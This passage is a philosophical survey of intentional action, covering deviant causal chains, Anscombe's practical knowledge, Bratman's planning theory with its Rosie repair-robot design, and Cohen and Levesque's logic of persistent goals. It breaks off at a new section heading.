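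Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others propose instead that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose will move his hands differently if the rope turns out to be sticky, or if he realises that a safety latch attaches the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's grip would fail in the same way regardless. This seems to be an important difference, but the sensitivity might come from somebody else. Suppose the climber can't move his hands, and a surgeon reads his intentions from a scanner and works his muscles electrically, making every adjustment he would want. His movements are as sensitive to circumstances as anyone's, but it is unclear whether he let go or the surgeon did it for him.

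In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever came before. He thought it was a mistake to start from causes at all. Guidance does not require constant adjustment. A driver coasting downhill may leave the wheel and pedals alone because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car, since he would step in if it began to drift. The climber has no such control over his hands as they give way.

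The guidance account also covers creatures that do not act on reasons in any demanding sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy behave purposefully, though perhaps not intentionally in the strict sense. The standard story requires an intention with a definite content, so it explains little about these cases.

Philosophers disagree about whether guidance repairs the causal theory or replaces it. Kieran Setiya adds it to the theory by requiring that the desire that starts a movement also keep guiding it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents it as an alternative. Either way, it matters who or what is guiding the movement. Part of the nervous system regulates a person's temperature by making them sweat, but sweating isn't an intentional action. Frankfurt therefore requires that we be able to identify the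 guiding mechanism with the person, but this is uncomfortably close to what a theory of action was supposed to explain. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds existing versions of the guidance theory problematic and argues that Anscombe's approach better respects the difference between an action and a mere movement.

None of these repairs was designed for the case of the pigs. The gunman guides his finger and could have moved it differently if he had wanted to, but events did not follow his plan. Mele and Moser therefore require that when an agent does one thing by doing another, events go roughly as the agent planned. David Armstrong had suggested something similar. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet into the victim and kill him, and the pigs were not part of that reasoning.

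It is unclear how closely events have to match the plan. If the poisoner expects the household to drink the water at dinner, and they make tea with it instead, he has still poisoned them on purpose. Most plans are too sketchy to settle which departures matter. Requiring a match also doesn't exclude the climber's case. People don't normally plan how their desires will move their fingers, so any plan he had would have been to loosen his hold and so drop the man, which is what happens.

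A causal theorist can combine the two approaches, using guidance for the climber and a rough match with the plan for the pigs. This gives the right result in both cases, but the theorist must still explain what guidance is and how close the match must be. Some philosophers hope psychology will fill in the details, for instance by showing that deviance involves a lapse of attention or a failure of fine motor control.

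Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a desire to cause an action, but he still held that reasons are causes. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing the laws that would predict which blows break which windows. He also thought his account was useful without this definition, because it explained acting with an intention in terms of beliefs, desires and movements, with no mysterious act of will. This position seems defensible, though it falls far short of fully explaining what makes a movement intentional. Anscombe and other critics regard the missing definition as a sign that the project was hopeless from the start.

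### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply to what a person is unaware of doing, so she concluded that an agent who acts intentionally knows what he is doing, and knows it without observation. I have to look to find out what somebody else is writing on a blackboard, but I know what I am writing without looking. People similarly know the position of their own limbs with their eyes shut.

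Anscombe called the agent's knowledge of his action *practical knowledge* and said, borrowing from Aquinas, that it is "the cause of what it understands". She meant that this knowledge is part of what makes the action the kind of action it is, not that it sets the body in motion, as desires do in Davidson's account. The third man understands his movements as a way of poisoning the household. Without some such understanding, they could equally count as exercise.

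Practical knowledge also sets a standard for the action. Anscombe imagines a man going round the shops with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. But if "butter" is on the man's own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and the list needs no correction. Intentions are like the shopper's list in this respect, while ordinary beliefs are like the detective's.

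The climber's case is easier to explain on this account. If his partner shouted "Why are you letting go?", he could only answer that his nerve had failed, which is a cause and not a reason. The case of the pigs is harder. As the gunman took aim, he could have said that he was killing the man, and why. The man then died because of what the gunman did, so Anscombe's followers need to explain why the death does not complete the killing that the gunman had begun. Sarah Paul has argued that rivals of the causal theory face their own versions of the problem of deviance, and this seems to be one of them.

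Davidson gave the best-known objection to practical knowledge. A man is writing on the top sheet of a thick stack, pressing hard and hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If he is in fact making ten copies, he is doing so intentionally, but he does not know that he is, or even believe it with any confidence.

Anscombe's defenders reply that whether he knows he is making ten copies depends on whether he gets another chance. Normally, he could look through the stack and make any missing copies afterwards, so he can know that he is making ten, just as a man with a half-full cistern can know that he is filling it. If he is in a copying tournament and has only one attempt, he does not know, but the defenders say that making all ten copies would then be too much of an accident to count as intentional.

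This second claim is hard to believe. A basketball player who makes two free throws out of three may well doubt that the next one will go in, but nobody thinks he scores by accident. Some experimental evidence also supports Davidson's verdict.

John Schwenkler adapts Anscombe's pump example into a more difficult case for her. A man has many cisterns to fill, and he knows that several are broken but not which ones. The one he is filling happens to be sound. He is filling it to poison the household, so he can answer the question "Why?", and he has full control over the pumping. Yet the most he can say is that he *thinks* he is filling it. His belief is true, but it would have been false if he had been working on one of the broken ones. Many philosophers hold that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

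Some of Anscombe's sympathisers have retreated to the claim that people usually know what they are doing. Davidson accepts that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. The copier knows that he is writing, and the man with the cisterns knows that he is pumping. These weaker claims are more plausible, but they largely give up Anscombe's interesting idea that we can know events in the outside world as directly as we know our own thoughts.

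H. P. Grice argued that if forming an intention includes coming to believe that one will carry it out, then deciding to do something is "licensed wishful thinking", because the belief does not rest on evidence. He thought instead that people know what they intend, and infer what they will do from that and their own abilities. Anscombe's followers object that this treats people as spectators of their own actions.

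Still, the copier's doubt is very different from the ignorance of the first man at the pump. The copier is trying to make ten copies and is unsure whether he is succeeding, while it has never occurred to the first man that he might be poisoning anybody. Even if intentional action does not require knowledge, it seems to require some awareness of what one is doing.

### On the way to doing something

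The reply about the half-full cistern relied on the fact that a person can be doing something they have not yet done. Thompson bases his theory on this fact. People often explain one unfinished action by another. The third man might say "I'm moving the handle because I'm pumping water" and "I'm pumping water because I'm poisoning them". If he said instead "I have pumped the water because I have poisoned them", it would sound as though he had promised to pump once they were dead. So the explanations that matter most for intentional action seem to apply while the action is going on, whereas Davidson's examples are typically of quick actions that are already over.

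If a man is pumping because he is filling the cistern, it seems to follow that he is pumping because he *intends* to fill it. Thompson explains this by treating intending as one way of progressing towards a completed action. Someone who decides to make an omelette checks the ingredients, goes out for milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. It would be arbitrary to pick one point in this sequence where intending to make the omelette stops and making it starts.

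The theory fits an intention to make an omelette better than it fits some other intentions. Someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. Someone can also intend to have wine or dessert but not both, and then it is unclear which action they are already on the way to performing.

The woman who meant to walk home by the shortest route but took a wrong turn presents a more serious difficulty. Thompson allows that progress towards an action can be very slight or ineffective, since a pedestrian is crossing the road even if a bus is about to hit her. But the pedestrian would have reached the other side if the bus had stopped, whereas the walker can't get home by the shortest route whatever happens next.

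A related view treats merely intending to do something as a defective form of doing it, much as some philosophers treat mere belief as a defective form of knowledge. On this view, the walker is failing to take the shortest route, and we understand her failure by comparing it with success. But something must determine what she is failing at, since her steps could equally be a successful start to a scenic walk. They are a mistake because she intends to take the shortest route, which is a good reason to regard the intention as a state of mind separate from her progress.

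### A logic for unfinished actions

Even if intending is not a form of progress, a theory of action should be able to describe progress. "She was crossing the road" does not imply that she ever crossed it. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*, after the imperfective, the grammatical form that describes an action as ongoing.

A man can be filling a cistern even if he stops halfway, but the logics of "sees to it that" can't express this. In all of the standard versions, if an agent sees to it that *p*, then *p* is true. So if the man was seeing to it that the cistern would be full, then it would be full. These logics therefore imply that a man who stopped halfway was never filling it.

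Müller, in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* (2005), turns this into a test for any operator O that is supposed to mean "is seeing to it that". There must be a possible situation in which the following is true:

```
P(O p)  ∧  ¬p  ∧  ¬P p  ∧  ¬F p
```

P means "it was the case that" and F means "it will be the case that". In words, the agent was seeing to it that *p*, but *p* is not true, never was and never will be.

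He starts with the example of somebody peeling an apple. She has decided to peel it, but she will have more choices to make before she finishes. The default each time is to carry on peeling, but she can't make these choices in advance, and she remains free to stop at each point. The logic therefore has to represent the defaults while leaving the choices open.

Neither of the obvious ways to do this works. The agent's present choice only covers the current step. A single history is too specific, because much of what happens depends on other people and on nature. Müller adds a *strategy*, which picks out one of the agent's available choices at every moment in the tree. We can then ask which histories might come about if he followed the strategy from now on. The definition has two conditions, like that of deliberative stit:

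```
a is seeing to it that p, at m, given a's strategy s, if and only if

(1)  p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ that a may reach
     by following s from m onwards
(2)  p is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ through m
```

Suppose a small cistern takes three strokes of the pump to fill, and a man can stop before any stroke.

```
m1 --- pumps --- m2 --- pumps --- m3 --- pumps ------ full
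  \                \                \
   \                \                \--- stops ----- not full
    \                \------------------- stops ----- not full
     \----------------------------------- stops ----- not full
```

His strategy is to pump at *m1*, *m2* and *m3*, and *p* is "the cistern will be full". If he follows the strategy, the cistern will be full, which satisfies condition (1). On the other three histories it won't be, which satisfies condition (2). So at *m1* he is filling the cistern. Suppose he pumps twice, gets bored and goes home. The cistern never fills, but it is still true that he was filling it at *m1*. Under deliberative stit, he could have seen to it that the cistern would be full only by making the last stroke, because his earlier choices didn't guarantee that it would be.

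The definition also implies that whether he is filling the cistern at *m1* does not depend on which history turns out to be actual. This seems right, since we can say what a man is doing without knowing whether he will finish.

Let *H* be the set of all histories through a moment, and *A* the set of those that the agent's strategy allows. *A* always contains at least one history. The agent is seeing to it that *p* exactly when *p* is true throughout *A* but not throughout *H*. Müller gives a short list of axioms and proves that they capture exactly this relationship. The axioms for "true throughout *A*" are those that logicians often use for belief. Just as a belief may be false, the actual history may lie outside *A*, because the agent may abandon his strategy.

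An earlier analysis by the linguist David Dowty used "inertia" futures, in which events continue as we would expect without interference. Critics complained that this explains very little unless we already know what counts as interference. Strategies avoid this problem when an agent is involved, but they can't explain how a house can be burning down even if rain puts the fire out before it does, since a fire has no strategy. Dowty's approach, though, applies with or without an agent.

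Müller's operator works better for the cistern example than for the road example. If a bus might come, no strategy guarantees that the pedestrian will reach the other side, so condition (1) fails and, on this account, she was never crossing the road. Müller acknowledges that hardly anyone has a strategy that works in every possible circumstance. He suggests that the model should include only the possibilities that matter in the context, and leaves the details to another paper. The burst pipe example raised the same problem for deliberative stit.

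Müller intends the strategy to represent an agent's current plans and intentions. But the operator implies that *p* is still possible, so it can't simply mean "intends". After her wrong turn, the walker still intends to get home by the shortest route, but she is no longer seeing to it that she does. The account also can't represent her as mistaken about the route, because a strategy specifies the actual turnings, regardless of how she thinks of them.

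The operator also treats the three men at the pump alike. If each man's strategy is to keep pumping until the cistern is full, then each sees to it that the house will have poisoned water, including the one who has never heard of the poison. Their strategies might differ elsewhere in the tree in a way that reflects their aims, since only the third man would plan to stop if he learned of a filter in the pipe. But the operator depends only on what is true on all the histories that a strategy allows, and that includes side effects as well as aims.

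## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

The would-be poisoner made up his mind on Monday, so on Tuesday he could reason from a decision, which his desires and beliefs alone had not given him. Michael Bratman explains this by arguing that people are planning creatures and that intentions are typically parts of plans.

Anscombe and most writers after her started from intentional action and hoped to extend their account to intentions for the future. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts with future intentions instead. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an intention that nobody has begun to carry out a "bare intention", and Bratman complains that this term hides most of what such intentions do.

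It isn't obvious why anyone needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, asks why we don't just decide what to do when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, and we often have too little of both when we need to act. Another is that people need to coordinate. A man who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange his weekend around the flight, and his wife can arrange to meet him.

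### Two equally good holidays

Suppose Clara has one free week in June. She could spend it by the sea or in the mountains, but not both, and she finds them equally attractive. What changes when she picks the mountains?

Her intention can't be a stronger desire for the mountains, because she may still like both ideas equally. Even having a strongest desire isn't enough for an intention. Bratman might want to go to the library at noon more than anything else and still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off for a concert.

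After Davidson accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do, he identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. If this means "more desirable than any alternative", Clara can't intend to go to the mountains, because she doesn't think they are better than the sea. If it means "no less desirable than any alternative", she judges this of both holidays and so intends to take both, although she knows this is impossible. Davidson added that nobody can intend what they believe they cannot do, but this doesn't rule out either intention, because Clara can take either holiday, just not both.

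According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*, Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson by arguing that a person in this position can drift until one option stands out. This might work for the donkey in the old puzzle, which stands between two identical bales of hay and will sooner or later wander closer to one. It works less well when the options are very different. If the hotel in the mountains took ten euros off the price, Clara would probably be just as undecided as before.

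The thesis *Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass* objects that plans don't solve the problem either, since no theory of practical reasoning determines which option the agent should choose. That is true, but Bratman only needs to explain how Clara can have settled the question of where to go when her desires and judgements leave it open.

### What a decision does

Bratman explains the intention by what it does once she has it. First, it controls her conduct, so she will normally set off when the day comes, whereas a desire is only one influence among others. Second, it resists reconsideration, so by default she does not weigh the sea against the mountains again every morning unless something relevant changes.

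The intention also affects the rest of her thinking. She now has to work out how to get to the mountains, and the intention rules out conflicting options, such as agreeing to look after a neighbour's dog that week. She can usually assume that she will be away and base other plans on that.

An agent's desires still matter, but within limits that her plan sets. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. He could still take a taxi or a bus, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He doesn't weigh taking the limousine against seeing his friend, or consider whether to go home at all.

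Plans can do this while leaving much open. Clara may have decided on the mountains without choosing a train or planning anything for the Wednesday. This is sensible if she can't foresee much about June, since she would have to redo many of the details if she settled them now.

### Two demands

Plans are useful in this way only if they fit together and the agent fills in any gaps before it is too late to act. Bratman treats both conditions as demands on a rational agent.

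The demand that intentions be consistent has a weaker and a stronger form. Intentions are *weakly consistent* if the agent could combine them into one internally consistent plan. They are *strongly consistent*, relative to the agent's beliefs, if that plan is also consistent with those beliefs. Roughly, it must be possible to carry out the whole plan while everything the agent believes is true. Other things being equal, rational intentions are strongly consistent, but rational desires don't have to be. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

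*Means-end coherence* requires agents to fill in their plans over time, deciding on each step by the time they believe they need to. Clara can wait until May to choose a train. But if she believes she has to book by Friday and lets Friday pass without deciding to book, her plan has become incoherent.

The demand covers only the steps she believes she has to *intend* to reach her end, not everything she knows her plan will involve. A skilled basketball player knows that a jump shot includes stopping on his left foot, but he need not intend this separately, because he can rely on his training.

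There are two ways to read this demand:

```
Narrow:  If you intend E, and believe that you must intend M
         to achieve E, then rationality requires you to intend M.

Wide:    Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe
         that you must intend M to achieve E, you intend M.
```

The narrow and wide versions look almost the same, but they give different results for the third man at the pump. He intends to poison the household on Friday and believes that to do it he must intend to turn up at the pump. The narrow version implies that rationality requires him to intend to turn up. The wide version only forbids intending the poisoning and having this belief while not intending to turn up, so he can also satisfy it by deciding not to poison anyone.

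Bratman later adopted the wide version from the philosopher John Broome. It fits Bratman's view that an intention is not an extra reason for doing what one intends. If it were, somebody could turn a bad decision into a good one just by making it, since the new reason might outweigh the reasons against it. Treating intentions as reasons would also make the requirement of coherence too weak. If the third man intends to poison the household but does nothing about it, he can't excuse himself by saying that his intention was only one consideration among many.

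A drawback of the wide version, however, is that it doesn't determine which part of the combination to give up. Clara could become coherent by booking a train, by abandoning the holiday, or by persuading herself that trains never fill up. The last option is clearly worse than the others, but only the rules for belief can explain why.

Bratman originally defended the demands on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who plan consistently and coherently tend, in the long run, to get more of what they rationally want. This does not show that keeping a particular intention is always rational.

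### Building it into a robot

Computer scientists had a practical interest in agents that have limited time to decide. The planning programs of the 1980s mostly searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and their designers assumed that the world would stay the same until the program had finished. Decision theorists took a list of options as given and asked which had the highest expected value. Real agents have to both come up with options and weigh them while the world keeps changing.

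In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design in which an agent's plans reduce how much it has to think. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a *plan library* of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. For example, the library may contain a recipe for replacing a part, but the agent intends to replace one this afternoon only if it has adopted a plan to do so.

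Options come from two places. The *means-end reasoner* looks at the gaps in the adopted plans and suggests ways to fill them, while the *opportunity analyser* suggests things to do in response to changes in the surroundings. Each option then goes through a filter:

```
means-end reasoner  ---\
                        >--- option --- fits existing plans? --- yes --> deliberate
opportunity analyser --/                        |

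no

|

triggers override? ----- yes --> deliberate

|

no --> ignore it
```

The *compatibility filter* checks whether an option fits the agent's plans, and the *override* checks whether it matters enough to consider even if it doesn't fit. The two checks run at the same time, although the drawing shows them in sequence. The agent then deliberates about the options that pass either check and forms new intentions, which join its adopted plans.

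For example, the robot Rosie repairs computer equipment. Her first task is to fix a terminal whose display has gone dark, and her means-end reasoner looks for a way to do it. Rosie knows that picture tubes often burn out and assumes that this one has, so she forms the intention to replace it and sets off with a new tube.

When Rosie arrives, she finds that somebody has turned the contrast all the way down. Her opportunity analyser proposes turning it up. This option fails the compatibility filter because she intends to fix the display by replacing the tube, but it also triggers the override, which opens that intention to reconsideration. Rosie compares the two repairs and finds that turning a knob is far cheaper. She drops her intention to replace the tube but keeps her intention to fix the display.

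It might seem that Rosie should always reconsider when she learns something new. But reconsidering takes time that she could spend on her next repair. Bratman and colleagues describe five more versions of the story, in which she may find that the old tube is repairable or that there is a different spare tube on the site:

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | She switches to a much cheaper repair |
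| The old tube is repairable | Yes | She switches to a slightly better repair, but the gain is smaller than the cost of working this out |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | She keeps her plan, and has wasted the time |
| The spare is worse than the tube she brought | No | She loses nothing |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | She misses a worthwhile improvement |
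| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | She is right to press on |

An agent is *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If the designer makes Rosie less likely to deliberate about minor repairs, she will also miss some good ones. If the override let her deliberate exactly when this would lead to a worthwhile change, the deliberation would be pointless, because she could take the new option whenever the override was triggered.

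The filter also has to run quickly, or it would use up the time it is meant to save. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, and let some conflicts through. Vague plans create fewer conflicts. For example, an agent's plan to spend all its cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy a book without specifying how to pay, because there may be another way to pay.

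Rosie is a thought experiment, and the paper is a specification rather than a report on a working machine. It leaves open how an agent should notice that a plan is becoming incoherent or that a belief has undermined it. Still, it makes Bratman's answer unusually concrete. Two agents with the same beliefs, desires and recipes would consider different options if they had adopted different plans.

### Hitting one of two targets

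If intentions must be consistent with one another, it is hard to defend what Bratman calls the Simple View, the natural idea that to do *A* intentionally, one must intend to do *A*.

The second man at the pump may be a counterexample, since he does not intend to poison the household, but only if he poisons them intentionally, which Anscombe denies. Bratman's main argument instead uses a video game example that does not involve side effects.

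Suppose a skilled player is trying to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and she doubts that she will succeed, but she hits the target in just the way she was trying to. She has hit it intentionally. Now suppose she is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2. She has still hit target 1 intentionally.

In the final case, the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets. If both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. She knows this, but hitting either target earns a reward, so she tries for both to improve her chance of hitting one. Again she hits target 1.

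1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
2. So, if the Simple View is true, she intends to hit target 1.
3. Her attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she can't hit both, so these intentions are not strongly consistent, and having them is irrational.
5. But there is nothing irrational about the way she is playing.

The Simple View must therefore be false.

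A defender could say that all she does intentionally is hit *one of the two targets*. This would be a good description if she fired a single gun at two targets standing close together. But in the linked games, she guides each hand by a different target, and she stops because she sees that she has hit target 1 in particular.

Bratman concludes that someone who acts intentionally must intend *something*, though not necessarily the thing she does intentionally. The player might intend to try to hit each target. Her hitting target 1 then counts as intentional because she wanted to hit it, tried to for that reason, and succeeded through her own skill in the way she was trying to. Bratman offers these as rough sufficient conditions and leaves a complete list to a fuller theory.

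Separating the two notions also helps us understand side effects. In another of Bratman's examples, someone runs a marathon in heirloom trainers, knowing throughout that he is wearing them down. Bratman thinks the runner wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to, because he is not at all disposed to work out *how* to wear them down. We can apply the same test to the men at the pump. If the pipe to the kitchen were closed, the third man would look for a way to open it, while the second would do so only if his job required it.

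Hugh McCann objected that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. The player aims her left hand with the intention of hitting target 1. Bratman has to say that this phrase is ambiguous and here refers to a "guiding desire" rather than an intention. But a theory of intention was supposed to explain what intending, acting intentionally and acting with an intention have in common. McCann's objection suggests instead counting the guiding desire as an intention and keeping the Simple View. The player then has two inconsistent intentions. She is under real pressure to be consistent, but her good reason for trying both outweighs it.

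This is a reasonable trade-off, particularly because Bratman himself requires consistency only when other things are equal. But it gives up a sharp difference between desires and intentions. If a person may have inconsistent intentions whenever that benefits her, others can no longer reliably infer from her intentions what she has ruled out.

Richard Holton and others have suggested a middle way, in which intentions come in degrees as beliefs do. Someone unsure about the weather can partly believe it will rain and partly believe it will stay dry, without contradicting herself. Similarly, the player may partly intend to hit each target. This allows a modified Simple View, on which acting intentionally requires at least a partial intention. The modified view seems right about the player, but it leaves more to explain about planning. She shouldn't arrange her evening on the assumption that she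 will hit target 2, so a partial intention evidently can't play all the roles that Clara's intention plays.

### Is an intention a kind of belief?

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, reject the separation between intentions and beliefs assumed so far. In their view, an intention is simply a belief about what one will do, held because of practical reasoning. Others think a belief is only one part of an intention.

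These views have a simple explanation of why it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go". They also explain the demand for consistency. If Clara intended to take both holidays, she would believe that she was going to take both and that she couldn't. These beliefs are inconsistent, so no special theory of planning is needed to explain her mistake. Means-end coherence may follow too, since a person who believes that she will reach the mountains, and that this requires taking a train, ought to conclude that she will take a train.

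There are well-known counterexamples. Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. If he thought about it, he would not believe that he was going to stop. One reply is that the agent only intends to *try*. This works better for the doubtful video game player than for the forgetful cyclist, who won't even try if he forgets about the bookshop.

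Kieran Setiya retreats to the weaker claim that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. This is plausible, but it loses most of the explanation of why a person's intentions should be consistent. Suppose that intending something required only the belief that one will probably do it. If Clara gives herself a 70 per cent chance of finishing a report before June and an independent 70 per cent chance of getting to the mountains, she has only a 49 per cent chance of doing both. She could then rationally intend each but not both together, even though plans are supposed to fit together.

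The explanation of coherence also has a gap. Suppose Clara believes that her sister will drag her onto the train whatever Clara decides. Her beliefs are then complete, but she has not formed an intention to take the train. Bratman asks why a demand on beliefs should lead someone to form an intention when the corresponding belief would satisfy it.

A view that treats intentions as beliefs must also explain how they differ from other beliefs about one's own future. David Velleman once proposed that an intention is an expectation that motivates its own fulfilment, helped by a general desire to know what one is doing. Bratman replied that people who expect to trip over a step should then be just as motivated to trip over it. Marušić and Schwenkler can rule this out, because nobody uses practical reasoning to reach the belief that they will trip. But then Clara's belief is an intention because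 she reached it by practical reasoning, and much of Bratman's theory was about how that reasoning works.

### Does anyone need a planning state?

Other critics accept most of what Bratman says about plans, and doubt that it takes a special state of mind to explain it. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, says that a person intends an outcome if she meets three conditions:

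- She desires the outcome.
- She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that doing something in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
- If she came to believe that the situation had arrived, this desire and belief would cause her to start doing it, without any more practical reasoning.

The third condition excludes people who have a desire and a relevant belief but have not yet put them together. It also means that the desire and belief control conduct by definition. Sinhababu explains the search for means by noting that desires direct attention. For example, people who want to get into their house start thinking about open windows when they find they have no key.

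He thinks resistance to reconsideration needs little explanation, since people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He thinks it does need explaining why one intention keeps out another, and here he appeals to beliefs about one's own future. Suppose Mike is convinced at eight in the morning that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library and will go there, though he has no wish to go now. He still won't make other plans for noon because he doesn't expect to be in a position to carry them out, which is also why he won't plan to issue a papal bull.

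Sinhababu also claims an advantage over Bratman because he can explain why some intentions are more stable than others. A hungry man at a pie-eating contest may intend to eat three pies but change his mind after the first because his desire has weakened, even though he has learned nothing new.

These are good explanations of how people usually behave. Clara's choice between holidays is harder for Sinhababu to explain. She wants both equally, so before she decides, neither desire is ready to move her without further thought, but afterwards one of them is. If her desires have not changed in strength, something else must have changed, and it can't be her belief that she will go to the mountains, because on his account she infers that from her intention. He might say that one desire grew slightly stronger when she decided. But then a similarly slight change should be enough to reverse her decision,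 and people's choices between equal options are often quite firm.

Sinhababu explicitly offers an account of how human intentions work, not of what makes them rational. He accepts that engineers could follow Bratman and build machines whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires, so his account is compatible with a machine like Rosie.

Sergio Tenenbaum's challenge is more radical because it also applies to the rational demands. He holds that a separate planning state is superfluous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* lists him with Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, who regard Bratman's special requirements as a myth. On this view, the reasons for being consistent and coherent are just people's reasons for acting one way or another. If Clara arranges a mountain holiday and promises to look after the neighbour's dog in the same week, she will fail to do one of the two. It is unclear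 what we add by saying that she has also broken a rule about intentions.

The same is true of actions that are already under way. Someone who is baking a cake has to keep the oven on for an hour and shouldn't agree to go out after ten minutes. We can explain this by saying that she is baking a cake, without mentioning a plan. It isn't clear why an action that takes until June should be different.

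Bratman could answer that his case for plans rests partly on the time and effort that thinking takes. Having already settled some questions saves work, whether or not settled questions come with rules of their own. Tenenbaum could agree, and say that remembering what one has settled is an ordinary part of doing anything that takes a long time. They would then largely agree about how people get things done. But Clara's case still favours Bratman a little. On the evening she decides, she hasn't packed or booked anything, and she likes the sea just as much as she did that morning. If she is nevertheless already pursuing the mountain holiday rather than the one by the sea, it is hard to see what could make this true other than her decision.

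## How can commitment to a goal be defined in logic?

Bratman explained what a decision does for the person who has made it, but he didn't specify exactly what would release her from it. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990) try to define these conditions. They build intention out of the simpler notions of belief, choice and sequences of events, and offer the result as a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action. Their paper became a standard reference in the field, and designers of industrial robots and teamwork software drew on it. In a computer science thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) restates the formulas and proposes repairs.

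### Worlds believed in and worlds chosen

Imagine that on Monday somebody asks a robot in an office building to deliver a parcel to Room 12.

In this theory, a possible world is a single endless sequence of events, with no branches. A robot that is unsure what will happen has many such worlds open to it. There are four basic operators:

```
(BEL x p)      p is true in every world that x's beliefs leave open
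(GOAL x p)     p is true in every world that x has chosen
(HAPPENS a)    the sequence of events a happens next
(DONE a)       the sequence of events a has just happened
```

Writing (DONE x a) adds that *x* is the agent of *a*. As in dynamic logic, "a; b" means *a* followed by *b*, and "p?" is a test that takes no time and succeeds only if *p* is true. So (HAPPENS a; p?) means that *a* happens next and *p* is true afterwards. Four abbreviations deal with time:

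```
◇p             p is true now or at some later time
□p             p is true now and at all later times
(LATER p)      p is false now but will be true:  ¬p ∧ ◇p
(BEFORE p q)   if q ever becomes true, p becomes true first
               or at the same time
```

The chosen worlds must be consistent with the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Levesque call this constraint *realism*. The robot can't choose a world where it takes the lift if it believes somebody has dismantled the lift.

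Under realism, whatever is true in all the worlds that the robot believes possible is also true in all the worlds it has chosen. Awkwardly, if the robot is certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, then it has the "goal" that the sun will rise tomorrow. In their course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) call the operator "choice" instead. This is less misleading, because the chosen worlds are the futures the agent has settled for, including the parts it can do nothing about.

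### From a goal to a persistent goal

An *achievement goal* is a goal to make true something that isn't true yet:

```
(A-GOAL x p)  ≡  (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
```

In English, *x* believes *p* is false, and *p* becomes true later in every world *x* has chosen. For the robot, *p* is "the parcel is in Room 12".

An achievement goal may disappear a moment later for no reason at all. A *persistent goal* may not:

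```
(P-GOAL x p)  ≡  (A-GOAL x p) ∧
                 [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                         ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
```

Under the new clause, *x* can drop the goal only after coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. This is the theory's definition of commitment.

It is a very strong form of commitment. If the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered, the robot still has to deliver it. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a reason, which the agent may drop when the reason lapses. Herzig and Lorini represent this by adding an unspecified side condition to the two ways out. If we call the reason *r* and let the side condition be that *x* believes *r* no longer holds, the definition becomes:

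```
(P-GOAL x p), relative to r  ≡
      (A-GOAL x p) ∧
      [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬r))
              ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
```

The table shows what each kind of goal allows when the robot's beliefs change. The reason is that the sender wants the parcel delivered.

| What the robot comes to believe | Achievement goal | Persistent goal | Persistent goal relative to the reason |
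|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is in Room 12 | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The parcel has burned and can never arrive | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The sender no longer wants it delivered | May drop | Must keep | May drop |
| The corridor is crowded | May drop | Must keep | Must keep |
| Nothing new | May drop | Must keep | Must keep |

All three goals end when the parcel arrives because each definition requires the robot to believe that *p* is false. They also end when the parcel burns because, under realism, the robot can't choose a world where the parcel arrives if it believes there are no such worlds.

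Whether the robot keeps the goal depends only on its beliefs. If it leaves the parcel in Room 21, mistaking it for Room 12, it no longer has the goal. The definition doesn't require it to take up the goal again when it discovers the mistake.

### When may an agent give up?

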